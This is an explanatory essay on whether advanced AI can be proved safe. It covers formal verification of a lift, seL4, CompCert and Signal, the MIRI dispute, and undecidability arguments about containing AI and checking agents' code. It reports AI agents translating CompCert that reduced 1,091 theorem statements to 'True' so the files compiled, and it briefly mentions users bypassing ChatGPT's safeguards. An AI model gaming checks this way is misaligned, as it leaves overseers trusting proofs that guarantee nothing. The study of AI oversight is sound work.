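# Can advanced AI be proved safe? The case against safety proofs, the probabilistic alternative, and the dispute over what MIRI wanted

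## What would it mean to prove that an AI system is safe?

Formal verification is a branch of computer science that uses machine-checkable logic to prove that a mathematical model of a system meets a written specification. Engineers use it on chips, operating systems and aircraft controllers, where a rare fault can kill people or cost a great deal of money. Since the 2000s some researchers have hoped to do something similar for artificial intelligence, and to have a proof before anyone switches on a system powerful enough to do serious damage. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), for example, argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that AI systems may soon be as critical to safety as aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices, and that above some level of risk developers should have to show that their systems are safe. Sceptics reply that nobody can prove this about a machine that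 acts in the open world, and that the realistic aim is a low, well-supported estimate of the risk.

The two camps often misunderstand each other because "safety proof" can refer to several claims of very different strength. A proof about a much simpler machine is a useful place to start.

### A lift that must not move with its door open

A lift in a building with four floors can serve as an example. The NuSMV group, which develops a program for checking such designs, wrote a model of one, and Artale's *An Elevator Controller* sets nearly the same lift as a student exercise. The cabin is at floor 1, 2, 3 or 4, and it is standing, moving up or moving down. The door is open or closed, and each floor has a button that is pressed or not pressed. The lift therefore has 4 × 3 × 2 × 2⁴ = 384 possible states. The controller, the software being checked, reads the state at every step and sends commands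 to the door, the engine and the buttons.

Everything around the controller is described by a world model, which is a mathematical description of the surroundings in which the system acts. The model represents passengers only crudely. An unpressed button may become pressed at any step, and the model does not predict when.

A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The one that matters here fits on a line:

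`AG (door.status = open -> cabin.direction = standing)`

"AG" means "in every state the lift can ever reach", so the line reads: whenever the door is open, the cabin is standing still.

Artale describes the controller's rules in plain words and leaves the students to turn them into code. While the cabin is moving, the controller sends the door no commands. While the door is open, it sends the engine no commands. If the door is closed and somebody has called from the cabin's own floor, the door opens. If somebody has called from a higher floor, the cabin goes up. Taken literally, these rules break the specification. Suppose the cabin is standing at floor 1 with its door closed, and two people press the buttons on floors 1 and 3 at the same moment. The door rule gives "open", the engine rule gives "up", and one step later the cabin is rising with its door open. The student has to add that the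 cabin stays put while anyone is waiting on its own floor.

With that addition, the specification can be proved. The lift starts with the cabin standing, so the specification holds at the start. Suppose it holds at some step. If the door is open, then the cabin is standing and the engine gets no command, so the cabin is still standing one step later. If the cabin is moving, then the door is closed and gets no command, so it stays closed. If the door is closed and the cabin is standing, the controller may open the door or start the engine, but never both. In each case the specification also holds at the next step, and therefore at every step after it. A program like NuSMV reaches the same result by beginning with the starting states and working out every state that could follow, until it finds no new ones. If it finds a state that breaks the specification, it prints the steps that led there.

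Even a lift that never moves would satisfy the specification, so the University of Toronto's *CSC2108F*, a course that sets a similar exercise, also asks students to check that every call eventually gets an answer.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers every input that the model allows, which here means every pattern of button presses over any length of time. It does not cover a broken door sensor, because the model has no sensor and its controller reads the door's true status directly. A real controller relies on a sensor's signal. If the sensor sticks at "closed" while the door is open, the controller may start the engine and move the cabin, even though the proof contains no mistake.

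Designers can put such faults into the model. The NuSMV group list seven, including a door stuck open and an engine stuck moving up, and ask which could lead to the cabin moving with its door open. A stuck door could, because if it jams open between floors, the specification fails at once, whatever the controller does. Someone still has to judge whether seven faults are enough. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, which concerns a far larger proof about the core of an operating system, accepts that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and that people must check them by other means.

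A proof's trusted base is everything the proof assumes without proving. For the lift, this includes the specification, the model of the door and engine, and the program that checked the proof. Kang and Jackson, in *Dependability Arguments with Trusted Bases*, extend the idea beyond the computer to physical parts and human operators, because the customer wants a fact about the world (the cabin never moves with its door open), while a programmer can only make the software follow a rule about signals (no "start" command while the sensor reads "open"). Following the rule keeps the cabin still only if the sensor and engine behave as assumed. Good design can make the trusted base smaller. A switch on the door that physically cuts power to the engine would remove the controller's software from the trusted base for this requirement, though it would add the switch.

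People easily overlook the specification, which is part of the trusted base. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) imagines a program that should split a number C into factors, whose specification is "produce A and B such that A × B = C". The programmer proves that the program meets it, types in 14 expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The proof is valid, but the programmer forgot to rule out 1 in the specification. Smith's other example concerns the world model. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, signalled a large Soviet missile attack because its radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon. A correctness proof would probably not have helped, since the designers had not thought of the moon and would have left it out of the specification too.

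### Proof and testing

A tester would ride in the lift. A hundred good trips show only that those trips went well, and they may not have included the double call from floors 1 and 3. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made this point when he said that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* adds that testing does amount to a proof when there are few enough possible inputs to try them all. The NuSMV program does roughly this to the model, which has 384 states. Nobody can try every input to a chatbot, because it accepts almost any text. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

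Tests have one advantage over proofs because they can run on the real lift, with the real sensor, and so can reveal faults that nobody thought to model. Tests on a simulated lift lack this advantage because, as Smith points out, a simulation only compares the program with the model a second time. Proofs and tests miss different faults, so a careful engineer wants both.

Proofs are also becoming easier to produce. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, recounts how a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a data compression library, into the programming language Lean in early 2026, ran the usual tests on it and then proved the translation correct for every possible input. As proofs become easier to produce, it matters more that the statements being proved are the right ones. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means.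 Software can settle the first question almost completely, but somebody has to read the statement and all its definitions to decide whether they express what people wanted.

### Four claims about one AI system

Now imagine that a company builds an AI system to run a city's waterworks. The system controls the pumps, doses the chlorine and can rewrite parts of its own software. The company announces that the system is "provably safe". It could mean any of these:

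1. An outcome proof: "If the city runs this system, things will turn out well for the people who live there."
2. A proof that a specification holds in a world model: "In every situation our model of the waterworks allows, the chlorine at every tap stays below 4 milligrams per litre."
3. A risk bound: "In our model, the probability that the chlorine at any tap reaches 4 milligrams per litre in a given year is at most one in 100,000."
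4. An internal-property proof: "Whenever the system rewrites its own software, the new version has the same goals as the old one."

For an outcome proof, the company would have to define "well", or at least what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues cite theoretical proposals for defining harm, but they also note that the word is vague and has disputed edge cases. The company would also need a description of the city that covers everything relevant, including residents, repair crews and anyone who might attack the system. Even then, it would have to show that the description is true of the actual city, which requires observation and can't be derived from axioms. At best, the company could have a proof about a model, along with good and possibly very strong reasons, short of proof, to accept the model and the definition of harm.

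Proving the claim about chlorine in the model is like the lift proof on a larger scale. The company has to describe the pipes, pumps and reservoirs, the possible sensor readings, the limit of 4 milligrams, and the AI system itself in a form that a verifier can analyse. Without a world model, Dalrymple and colleagues explain, a verifier can only check rules that relate the system's inputs to its outputs, such as a cap on the dose of chlorine per minute. A modest dose can still be dangerous if it goes into a pipe where the water has almost stopped flowing, and a verifier needs a model of the pipes to detect this. The residents are harder to describe than the pipes. One option is to treat them as the lift model treats passengers, by allowing them to draw water in any pattern within a wide range and requiring the specification to hold for every pattern. The company then doesn't have to predict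 what people will do, but the proof is harder.

A risk bound needs all of that, plus probabilities for pump failures, sensor drift and several faults occurring together. In return, the company can acknowledge that failures will sometimes happen. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) draws the same distinction between systems guaranteed to meet their specification and systems guaranteed to meet it with a given probability. Both kinds of guarantee belong to the research programme known as Guaranteed Safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues treat the stricter one as a risk bound of zero, so the mathematical difference is small. A bound is an upper limit, not a forecast. If the model is right, the proof shows that the true probability is no higher than one in 100,000, but it may be far lower.

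An internal-property proof needs no model of the city. The company has to define the system's program, what a rewrite is, and, most difficult, what it means for a program to have a goal. Then it has to show that every permitted rewrite leaves the goal unchanged. That could be very useful for a system that rewrites itself many times, because small changes to its goal might add up. But if the company gave the system a bad goal, the proof would still hold, and the system would keep that goal through every rewrite.

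### MIRI

Internal-property proofs are at the centre of a long argument about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI (2013) announced its present name that January. Its early work was on what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, a powerful AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay that way. In recent years it has turned to AI governance and warning the public. Critics have often accused Yudkowsky of demanding a "provably friendly" AI, but MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* disputes this reading.

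### Safety margins

People who doubt that proofs are available often ask for a safety margin instead. The term comes from engineering, and even there the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Definition of Generalized Concepts of Safety Margins* (2005) calls it "fuzzy". To show a margin, designers of a nuclear plant usually choose a set of severe accidents, predict a quantity such as temperature under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, and check that the result stays under the regulator's limit. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 drew attention to sequences of events outside the chosen set. For any limit, some conceivable sequence will exceed it, so analysts also have to ask how often that happens.

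For an AI system, the safety margin is the gap between a cautious estimate of the probability of failure and the highest probability judged acceptable. If the city will accept one dangerous chlorine incident in 10,000 years and a cautious estimate is one in 100,000 years, the margin is a factor of ten. The estimate might come from a risk bound, or from tests, operating records and expert judgement, without any theorem.

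A judgment about "safety proofs" therefore depends on which of the four claims the speaker means. Someone can think an outcome proof for the waterworks is impossible and still expect engineers to prove a useful bound on the chlorine.

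## What do proofs about ordinary software guarantee, and what do they leave out?

Engineers have written proofs like the lift proof for a handful of programs that people rely on. Those programs are the best evidence of what a proof guarantees, what it takes to produce, and how a verified system can still fail.

### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that decides which program may use the processor and which parts of memory each program may touch. An attacker who finds a bug there may be able to take over everything else on the machine. In 2009 a team in Sydney finished a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code does what its specification prescribes, and Klein (2009) describes how they did it.

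The team wrote an abstract specification of the kernel's behaviour, about a third as long as the C code, and proved that the code refines it. Roughly, this means that whenever the C program takes a step, the specification allows a matching step that leaves the two in corresponding states. The proof then proceeds step by step, as it did for the lift. The model does not limit what programs running on the kernel try to do, so the proof covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. If the assumptions hold, no program can crash the kernel, trap it in an infinite loop or subvert it with a buffer overflow (an attack that writes more data into a slot than it can hold).

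Verifying the kernel took much more work than writing it. The 8,700 lines of C took 2.2 person-years, including a prototype. The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 9 went into general tools and libraries, and is 200,000 lines long according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel. Klein expected the proof for a second kernel of this kind to take about six person-years. Student projects and an early port had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and verification uncovered another 144.

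The theorem leaves out about 1,200 lines of the kernel's start-up code and, on Arm processors, about 340 lines of hand-written assembly. The original proof also assumed that the C compiler was correct. On some processors, a later proof covers the binary, the file of instructions that the processor runs, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted there. The seL4 project still assumes that the hardware behaves as modelled and that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory. A separate proof that secrets don't leak applies only to the channels in the model. Real hardware has others. For example, a program may be able to infer a secret from how long an operation takes.

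Klein concedes that the proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification, but replies that the specification is much shorter and uses simpler concepts, and that whole classes of bugs are gone.

### A compiler and a helicopter

A correct program can still misbehave if the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, makes a mistake. Xavier Leroy's CompCert is a C compiler proved not to make such mistakes. If it successfully compiles a program, every observable behavior of the compiled version is one the source program allowed. The guarantee no longer holds once the source program does something C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array.

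*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first verified version of CompCert took about three person-years of work, spread over five years, and that the theorem covers only part of the process. It applies after CompCert has read the program's text and turned it into a structured form, and before an assembler and a linker turn the output into a file that can run. The software that does the initial reading, the assembling and the linking has no proof.

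The American defence research agency DARPA tested verified software on vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. In 2013, professional hackers hired by DARPA broke into Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself, and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a flight four years later, after engineers had rebuilt the software around seL4. With a safety pilot on board, rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer in mid-air. The attack compromised some subsystems but couldn't affect the safe operation of the aircraft.

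Nobody had proved that the camera software was safe. The team explain the design using a quadcopter with a similar layout. The camera software runs inside an isolated copy of Linux and can reach the flight computer only through one small component, which forwards commands only if they really come from the ground station. seL4's theorems guarantee the isolation between components. The team assumed that the small component and its cryptography were correct, excluded radio jamming, and had no proof that the vehicle as a whole was secure. Boeing's own engineers, who weren't specialists in formal verification, did most of the rebuilding.

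This was only one test flight, and a different attack might have worked. Still, HACMS is an encouraging precedent for AI because it suggests that a theorem about a small, well-understood barrier can protect a system far too large to verify, even when one component behind the barrier is hostile.

### Signal's encryption

Until recently, proofs of this kind covered about ten thousand lines of code and took specialists years. On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind presented one that took four weeks. Its researchers used AlphaProof Code, a system in which AI agents write proofs, to verify the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) quotes Pushmeet Kohli and Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind, who call this the first time anyone has formally verified the implementation of such a widely deployed protocol, with or without AI.

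The proof covers libsignal, the library that carries out the protocol, as compiled for Linux on 64-bit Arm processors. Because the team worked on the binary, they didn't have to trust the compiler that produced it. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes the stages. Agents first wrote definitions in Lean of what each processor instruction does and how registers, memory and Linux processes behave. Researchers and AI models then turned Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. About 1.2 million lines of Lean deal with the reasoning behind the protocol, and another 5.3 million show that the binary's instructions behave as that reasoning requires. The agents also audited the result and flagged one per cent of the codebase for people to check.

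According to Libnanews, the proofs cover two parts of the protocol. PQXDH is the opening exchange, in which two people agree on a shared secret even if one is offline. The Triple Ratchet keeps changing the keys during the conversation, so someone who steals one key can read only a limited stretch of messages. The team proved that these parts provide confidentiality, authentication (each person is really talking to the other) and protection of messages before and after certain temporary break-ins.

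The guarantee depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description being right, and Lean can't check them against anything. That is one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof, which is a good ratio, but it is still roughly three times as many lines as the seL4 kernel has. The proof also leaves out the low-level cryptographic routines. The team replaced each with a contract, a statement of what the routine should do, and assumed that the real routine fulfils it.

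A specification can be too weak to guarantee much, like the lift's door rule on its own. To guard against this, the researchers put two long-fixed bugs back into a copy of Signal's code. Each time, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. The test shows that the specification isn't useless, but not that it is complete, because the team tried only two bugs and knew about both beforehand. The analysis found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal's code it covered.

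The proof doesn't cover the rest of the Signal app, so it probably wouldn't catch malicious code added to the app to copy messages, as Tom's Hardware points out. Changing the keys doesn't help either while an intruder still has access to the secrets on the phone. DeepMind also had a head start, because the Signal Foundation had already verified smaller portions of the code in a public project called Signal Shot, according to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026). The new work took four weeks, but the article says Google declined to reveal what it cost.

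### How verified systems fail

IronFleet, a system for coordinating several computers, is on Klein and colleagues' list of breakthroughs in verification. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) examines IronFleet and two other verified systems, Verdi and Chapar. By reading and testing the code, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs, including some that crashed servers or gave clients wrong answers. Eleven were in the unverified layer that connects the verified code to the network and the disk. In Verdi, for example, a server that crashed while saving its state could lose data. Three other bugs were in specifications and two were in the verification tools. The researchers found no errors in the verified protocols, although such errors are common in unverified systems.

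CompCert has a similar record. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues fed randomly generated programs to a range of compilers and reported more than 325 bugs. The CompCert bugs were in the part that reads the program's text, which had no proof at the time, and in the model of one processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. After about six CPU-years of testing, they couldn't find a program that the latest development version translated wrongly, though they found such programs for every other compiler they tried.

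Both studies support the same view of proofs. The proved part is extraordinarily reliable, and the remaining faults gather at its edges.

Some bugs in verified cryptographic software have been in the specification itself. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes how the developers of *libcrux*, a verified library, integrated part of it into Signal's code. Symbolic Software (2026), a firm in a public dispute with the library's makers, reported three bugs in it. One was in a proof that the documentation described as complete, and the other two were in the specification of ML-KEM, a key-agreement method meant to withstand quantum computers. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes related mistakes in security software that AI agents had written and proved. Mistakes in an encoder and a key derivation got past the proofs because the official standards are written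 in ordinary prose, which a prover can't compare with code.

Most proofs about software also depend on the assumption that a memory cell keeps its value until something writes to it, but hardware can violate this assumption. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed, in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, that a program can change cells it has no permission to access by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows of memory, which disturbs the cells' electrical charge. They produced such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A year later Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien of Google used this effect, known as rowhammer, to take control of a Linux system from an ordinary program. The conclusion of a valid proof like seL4's could be false on a machine with this flaw.

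### "Provable security" in cryptography

Cryptographers have called some of their methods "provably secure" for decades. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, drew on their experience in a 2013 post explaining that MIRI didn't expect certainty from proofs. He pointed out that a proof may assume a problem is hard when nobody has shown that it is, that its model of the attacker may leave out a real attack, and that the proof itself may be wrong.

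Michael Rabin's encryption method of 1979 illustrates the first two. The sender treats the message as a number, squares it, divides the result by a large number *n*, and sends the remainder. Only the recipient knows the two primes whose product is *n*. Rabin proved that anyone who can reliably undo the squaring can also find the primes. So the method is secure if large numbers are hard to factor, which most cryptographers believed but nobody had proved.

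Rabin's theorem applies to an attacker who only intercepts messages. An attacker who can also get the recipient's machine to decrypt numbers of their choice can break the method completely. For example, if *n* = 77, the attacker might pick 10, square it to get 100, and submit 23, the remainder after dividing by 77. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave this remainder, namely 10, 32, 45 and 67, and the machine has no information about which one the attacker picked. If it returns 45, the attacker subtracts 10 and gets 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77, so the secret primes are 7 and 11. The answer 32 would work as well. If the machine returns 10 or 67, the attacker learns nothing and tries again with a new number. Real values of *n* have hundreds of digits, but the attack is just as easy. It uses the same reasoning as Rabin's proof, which shows how to use any machine that undoes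 the squaring to find the primes.

As an example of an error in a proof, Muehlhauser cited ordered multisignatures (OMS), which let several parties sign a message in a fixed order. Alexandra Boldyreva and colleagues introduced them in a 2007 paper that included security proofs for its schemes. Two years later, another team showed how to forge signatures in one of those schemes.

Machine checking is a good but imperfect remedy for errors of logic. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) reports an experiment with a Lean feature that accepts the output of compiled code without checking it in the kernel, the small program that normally checks every step. Because the code had been compiled from an outdated version of a definition, the researchers were able to prove "False", from which any statement follows. *AXLE* (2026), which describes a set of tools for Lean, warns that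 users can also add axioms or redefine notation so that a file compiles without proving the intended statement. The tools include a stricter checker that compares the file with a separate statement of the theorem and rejects unfamiliar axioms.

People can avoid most of these traps by using strict settings. The seL4 project says its assumptions about hardware and start-up code are much more likely to cause problems than the proof checker. Machine checking does not address those assumptions or Rabin's two weaknesses. DeepMind's proof about Signal also depends on assumptions about cryptographic routines and on a model of the attacker.

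### Can anyone prove a physical program correct?

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis rejected program proofs long before these examples existed. They argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, discussed it, simplified it and used it elsewhere. They thought nobody would give proofs about programs this attention, because such proofs are long and dull. They added that a specification for real software would be about as long and intricate as the software.

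The usual reply to the complaint about readers is that a computer can check a proof too dull for people to read, so nobody needs to read the 6.5 million lines about libsignal. The remark about specifications has held up better. seL4's specification is much shorter than its code, which counts against the remark, but people still have to read specifications and argue about them, which is the sort of social process the three authors had in mind.

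James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that an algorithm is an abstract object that people can prove things about, but a program running on a computer is a physical process, and claims about physical processes depend on observation. Proof alone can therefore never guarantee how the computer will behave. The article provoked angry letters from computer scientists, and defenders of verification replied that they had never claimed certainty about physical machines. An engineer's calculations about a bridge also concern a model, and they are still useful.

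Fetzer is right about the logic, and rowhammer illustrates his point clearly. But proofs are still useful. The verified parts of CompCert and IronFleet held up much better on real machines than comparable unverified software. Fetzer's argument counts against only one of the four claims about the waterworks, the outcome proof.

### When proofs become cheap

The practical objection to verification used to be the labour it took. Verifying 8,700 lines took 20 person-years, which hardly anyone could spare. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (December 2025) expected AI to change this, although a specialist still had to guide the process at the time. Much of that change has now happened. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports that an AI model produced a set of proofs in 15 minutes for $4.14.

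In the new work on CompCert, Wang and colleagues translated its proofs into Lean from the language of another proof assistant, Rocq. The source files came to 149,038 lines. One expert directed a team of AI agents and finished in about six weeks, with all 4,908 proof obligations met. Only three of the expert's 1,071 interventions gave technical direction. AI also reduces the work of changing verified software. An OpenAI model spent 24 hours improving the Lean version, and compiled test programs then ran in 11.7 per cent less time than with the original CompCert, while the correctness theorem still held. These figures slightly overstate what the agents can do, because in a translation someone has already decided what to prove.

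Even so, the translation nearly went wrong at that point. The agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements, leaving most proofs for later. The files compiled, but a first audit found that the agents had reduced 1,091 statements to "True", a proposition that holds whatever the compiler does. Lean would have accepted a proof of every one. The reviewers, also AI agents, caught the errors by comparing the new statements with the old ones in Rocq. A developer who asks agents to specify a new system can't make this check, because there is no trusted original.

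DeepMind's researchers had a similar experience with Signal, where most of their effort went into specifications. They write that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", which is why people reviewed each specification. In The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*, Chaudhuri rejects a world in which AI writes both the goals and the proofs, which he compares to sitting an exam you set yourself. His objection is stronger when the system being verified is an AI whose intentions people doubt. A Lean proof from such an AI is still useful because a small, independent program can check it, but people would have to examine any specification it wrote as carefully as a contract drafted by the other side.

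Costs still matter for deciding where to use proofs. *please measure verification burden* warns that designers of AI security schemes who assume proof is cheap may end up with a plan they can't afford, while those who assume it is hopeless may miss cases where it is cheap. Google has not said how much the Signal work cost. It is also unclear how far the methods will scale, and Chaudhuri himself thinks they are a long way from covering all the world's software.

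AI agents might now verify the waterworks' control code for very little money, but the company would still have to survey the pipes and find out how the sensors fail. Cade Metz, writing in The New York Times, makes the same point about ordinary applications, whose designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using them. Signal was a favourable case because cryptographers have worked for decades on exact definitions of a secret message and of an attacker, and DeepMind's team could start from those. The company would have much less to start from in defining harm to the people of a city.

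## Do theorems of logic and computability rule out safety proofs?

Some researchers argue that even if the waterworks company could define harm exactly, a safety proof would be impossible because of theorems that Kurt Gödel, Alan Turing and Henry Gordon Rice proved between 1931 and 1953. Nobody disputes the theorems, but researchers disagree about what they mean for AI, mostly over whether a method of proof has to work for every possible program or only for the one somebody intends to run.

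### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to write a program that determines, for any program and input, whether that program will eventually finish or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no such program can exist.

Suppose someone had solved Turing's problem with a program, Halts, that determines whether any given program finishes on a given input. A programmer could then use Halts to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program P and runs Halts to find out whether P finishes when given its own text as input. If Halts outputs yes, Contrary loops forever, and if Halts outputs no, Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore loops forever if Halts outputs that it will finish, and finishes if Halts outputs that it won't. Halts is wrong either way, so it can't solve Turing's problem.

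Watching a program run can show that it finishes, but it can't show that the program will run forever, because one that is still going after a year might finish tomorrow.

Rice's theorem of 1953 extends this to almost everything else people might want to know about a program's behaviour. If some programs have a behavioural property, such as printing the letter X at some point, and others lack it, no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property. Safety is usually a matter of behaviour, so the theorem usually applies to it. The theorem doesn't cover facts about a program's text or structure. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting.

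### From halting to harm

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply this reasoning to an AI far more intelligent than any human. They generously assume that someone can state in a programming language what counts as harming people, then argue as follows.

1. Suppose there is a program, Harm, that takes any program and any input and always works out correctly whether running the one on the other would harm people.
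2. Write a program called HaltHarm. It takes a program T and an input I, and runs T on I in isolation, where T can't affect anybody. If T finishes, HaltHarm then carries out a routine that harms people.
3. HaltHarm harms people if T finishes on I, and only then. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets to the harmful routine.
4. So anyone who wants to know whether T finishes on I can run Harm on HaltHarm and read off the answer. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can, and therefore Harm can't exist.

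*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that there is no such number, and mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it. The program is short and easy to read, yet anyone who certified that it never opens the safe would have proved the conjecture. Pérez-Acle ran it up to about two million and the safe stayed shut, but that doesn't prove it always will. If a program breaks a rule of the form "never do this", running it will eventually reveal the violation, but no method can confirm compliance for every program that complies.

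To extend this argument to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that such a machine must be able to run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. Predicting the machine would then involve predicting every program, so they conclude that nobody can write software that stops it when, and only when, its actions would be harmful.

### Every program, or this one?

The article got a lot of press, some of which presented it as a proof that AI safety is impossible. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge objected within weeks. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Similarly, Rice's theorem concerns a procedure for judging arbitrary programs, but engineers want to know about particular programs,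 and some of these, such as the lift controller and seL4, have proofs.

CSER also questions the added assumption that the AI runs arbitrary programs. Engineers could build one that doesn't, and it isn't clear why a very intelligent system would need to, since the useful routines are those likely to finish and help with the problem at hand.

This reply is correct, but AI companies have mostly not chosen the design it describes. Today's agents write code and run it. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) study such agents as language models of fixed size connected to a general-purpose computer, and prove that no algorithm can decide, for every such agent, whether it will ever run a dangerous program. Limiting an agent to approved tools doesn't solve the problem if one of them is an interpreter (a program that runs other programs), because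 the agent can give the interpreter a dangerous program as data. The paper's title is stronger than its theorems, though, since Franco and Gershenson accept that someone might be able to prove a particular agent safe.

### A loop with a fixed limit

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that developers should start from parts with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties, rather than build an arbitrary AI and then look for a proof.

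Suppose the waterworks system looks for a cheaper pumping schedule every night. A programmer could write an open-ended loop:

```
repeat until a schedule is good enough:
    try another schedule
```

Whether this ever finishes depends on whether a good enough schedule exists, and that could be a very hard question. Putting a limit on the loop removes the difficulty:

```
repeat at most 1,000 times:
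    try another schedule
    if it is good enough, use it and stop
use the standard schedule
```

If each try takes at most one second, multiplying that by the maximum number of tries proves that the search ends within 17 minutes. The programmer has written a program that is easy to prove will halt, which doesn't require solving the halting problem in general.

Much the same applies to language models. A simple neural network performs a fixed number of operations for each answer, so it always finishes. A chatbot produces text piece by piece until it generates an end marker, which might never come, so operators cut it off after a set number of pieces. Melo and colleagues warn that if engineers put the chatbot inside another loop to make an agent, the agent is no longer guaranteed to finish unless they limit that loop too.

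A program that always finishes can still do harm, for example by ordering a dangerous dose of chlorine, but it can in principle be checked on every possible input. If the input has 20 bits, there are about a million inputs to try. With 300 bits there are more inputs than atoms in the observable universe, so Melo and colleagues suggest having a second program, the judge, examine each output before it takes effect. The system replaces any output that fails with a harmless standard one. The waterworks could check its schedules this way without anyone understanding the network that proposed them. Someone would still have to write the judge, and the guarantee is only as good as the judge's definition of an acceptable schedule.

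Undecidability never matters in practice, because every real computer has a finite memory and so a finite number of states, but that number can be enormous. The lift had 384 states, while a memory of one million bits has 2^1,000,000. Limiting a program's running time doesn't make checking quick either. Pérez-Acle describes a program that runs the checker on its own text and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. If the program has T steps in which to act, any checker that finishes much sooner will be wrong about it. A checker that is always right must therefore sometimes run for about T steps, as long as it takes to run the program in a sandbox. Franco and Gershenson prove something similar about agents with limited memory and running time. Deciding whether they are safe is possible but PSPACE-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

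### What the restriction costs

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the proposal to use only restricted programs and rejected it. They argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change needs a general-purpose programming language and must take the state of the world as input, and that formal verification can't handle either.

The point about languages is weak. C is a general-purpose language, and seL4's C code has a proof. Whether a proof is possible depends on the particular program. The point about the world as input is better, but it concerns the difficulty of modelling the world, which is unrelated to the halting problem.

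They also say that, at best, people will have to accept a small but positive error rate. That holds for a checker that must always answer yes or no. A checker that may also decline to answer can avoid approving any harmful programs, but it will turn away some harmless ones. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, works this way and rejects whatever it can't prove safe.

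Pérez-Acle proves that such a checker would reject infinitely many safe programs, but the share it rejects depends on the method and the programs. He first tried the crudest rule, accepting only machines that contain no forbidden operation at all. Among all three-state machines of a simple kind, this rule accepted 71.9 per cent of the safe ones, but among five-state machines it accepted only 47.3 per cent. Better methods, tested on a different population of 483,641 very short programs, certified 98.2 per cent as safe without a mistake.

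Hard cases are also rare among randomly generated programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and a trial run of 128 steps exposed every unsafe program he could identify. Random programs are a poor guide to code that an AI writes to get past a check. But if the checker blocks every program it can't prove safe, an AI gains little by writing one that is hard to analyse, because that program won't run.

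The real drawback of requiring an agent to supply a proof with every piece of code is that it will sometimes find a useful program but no proof for it. It will then have to use a slower or less capable version, or do nothing. Making proofs easier to produce reduces this problem, but nobody has measured how much capability a general agent would lose under such a rule.

### Safe, trusted and generally intelligent

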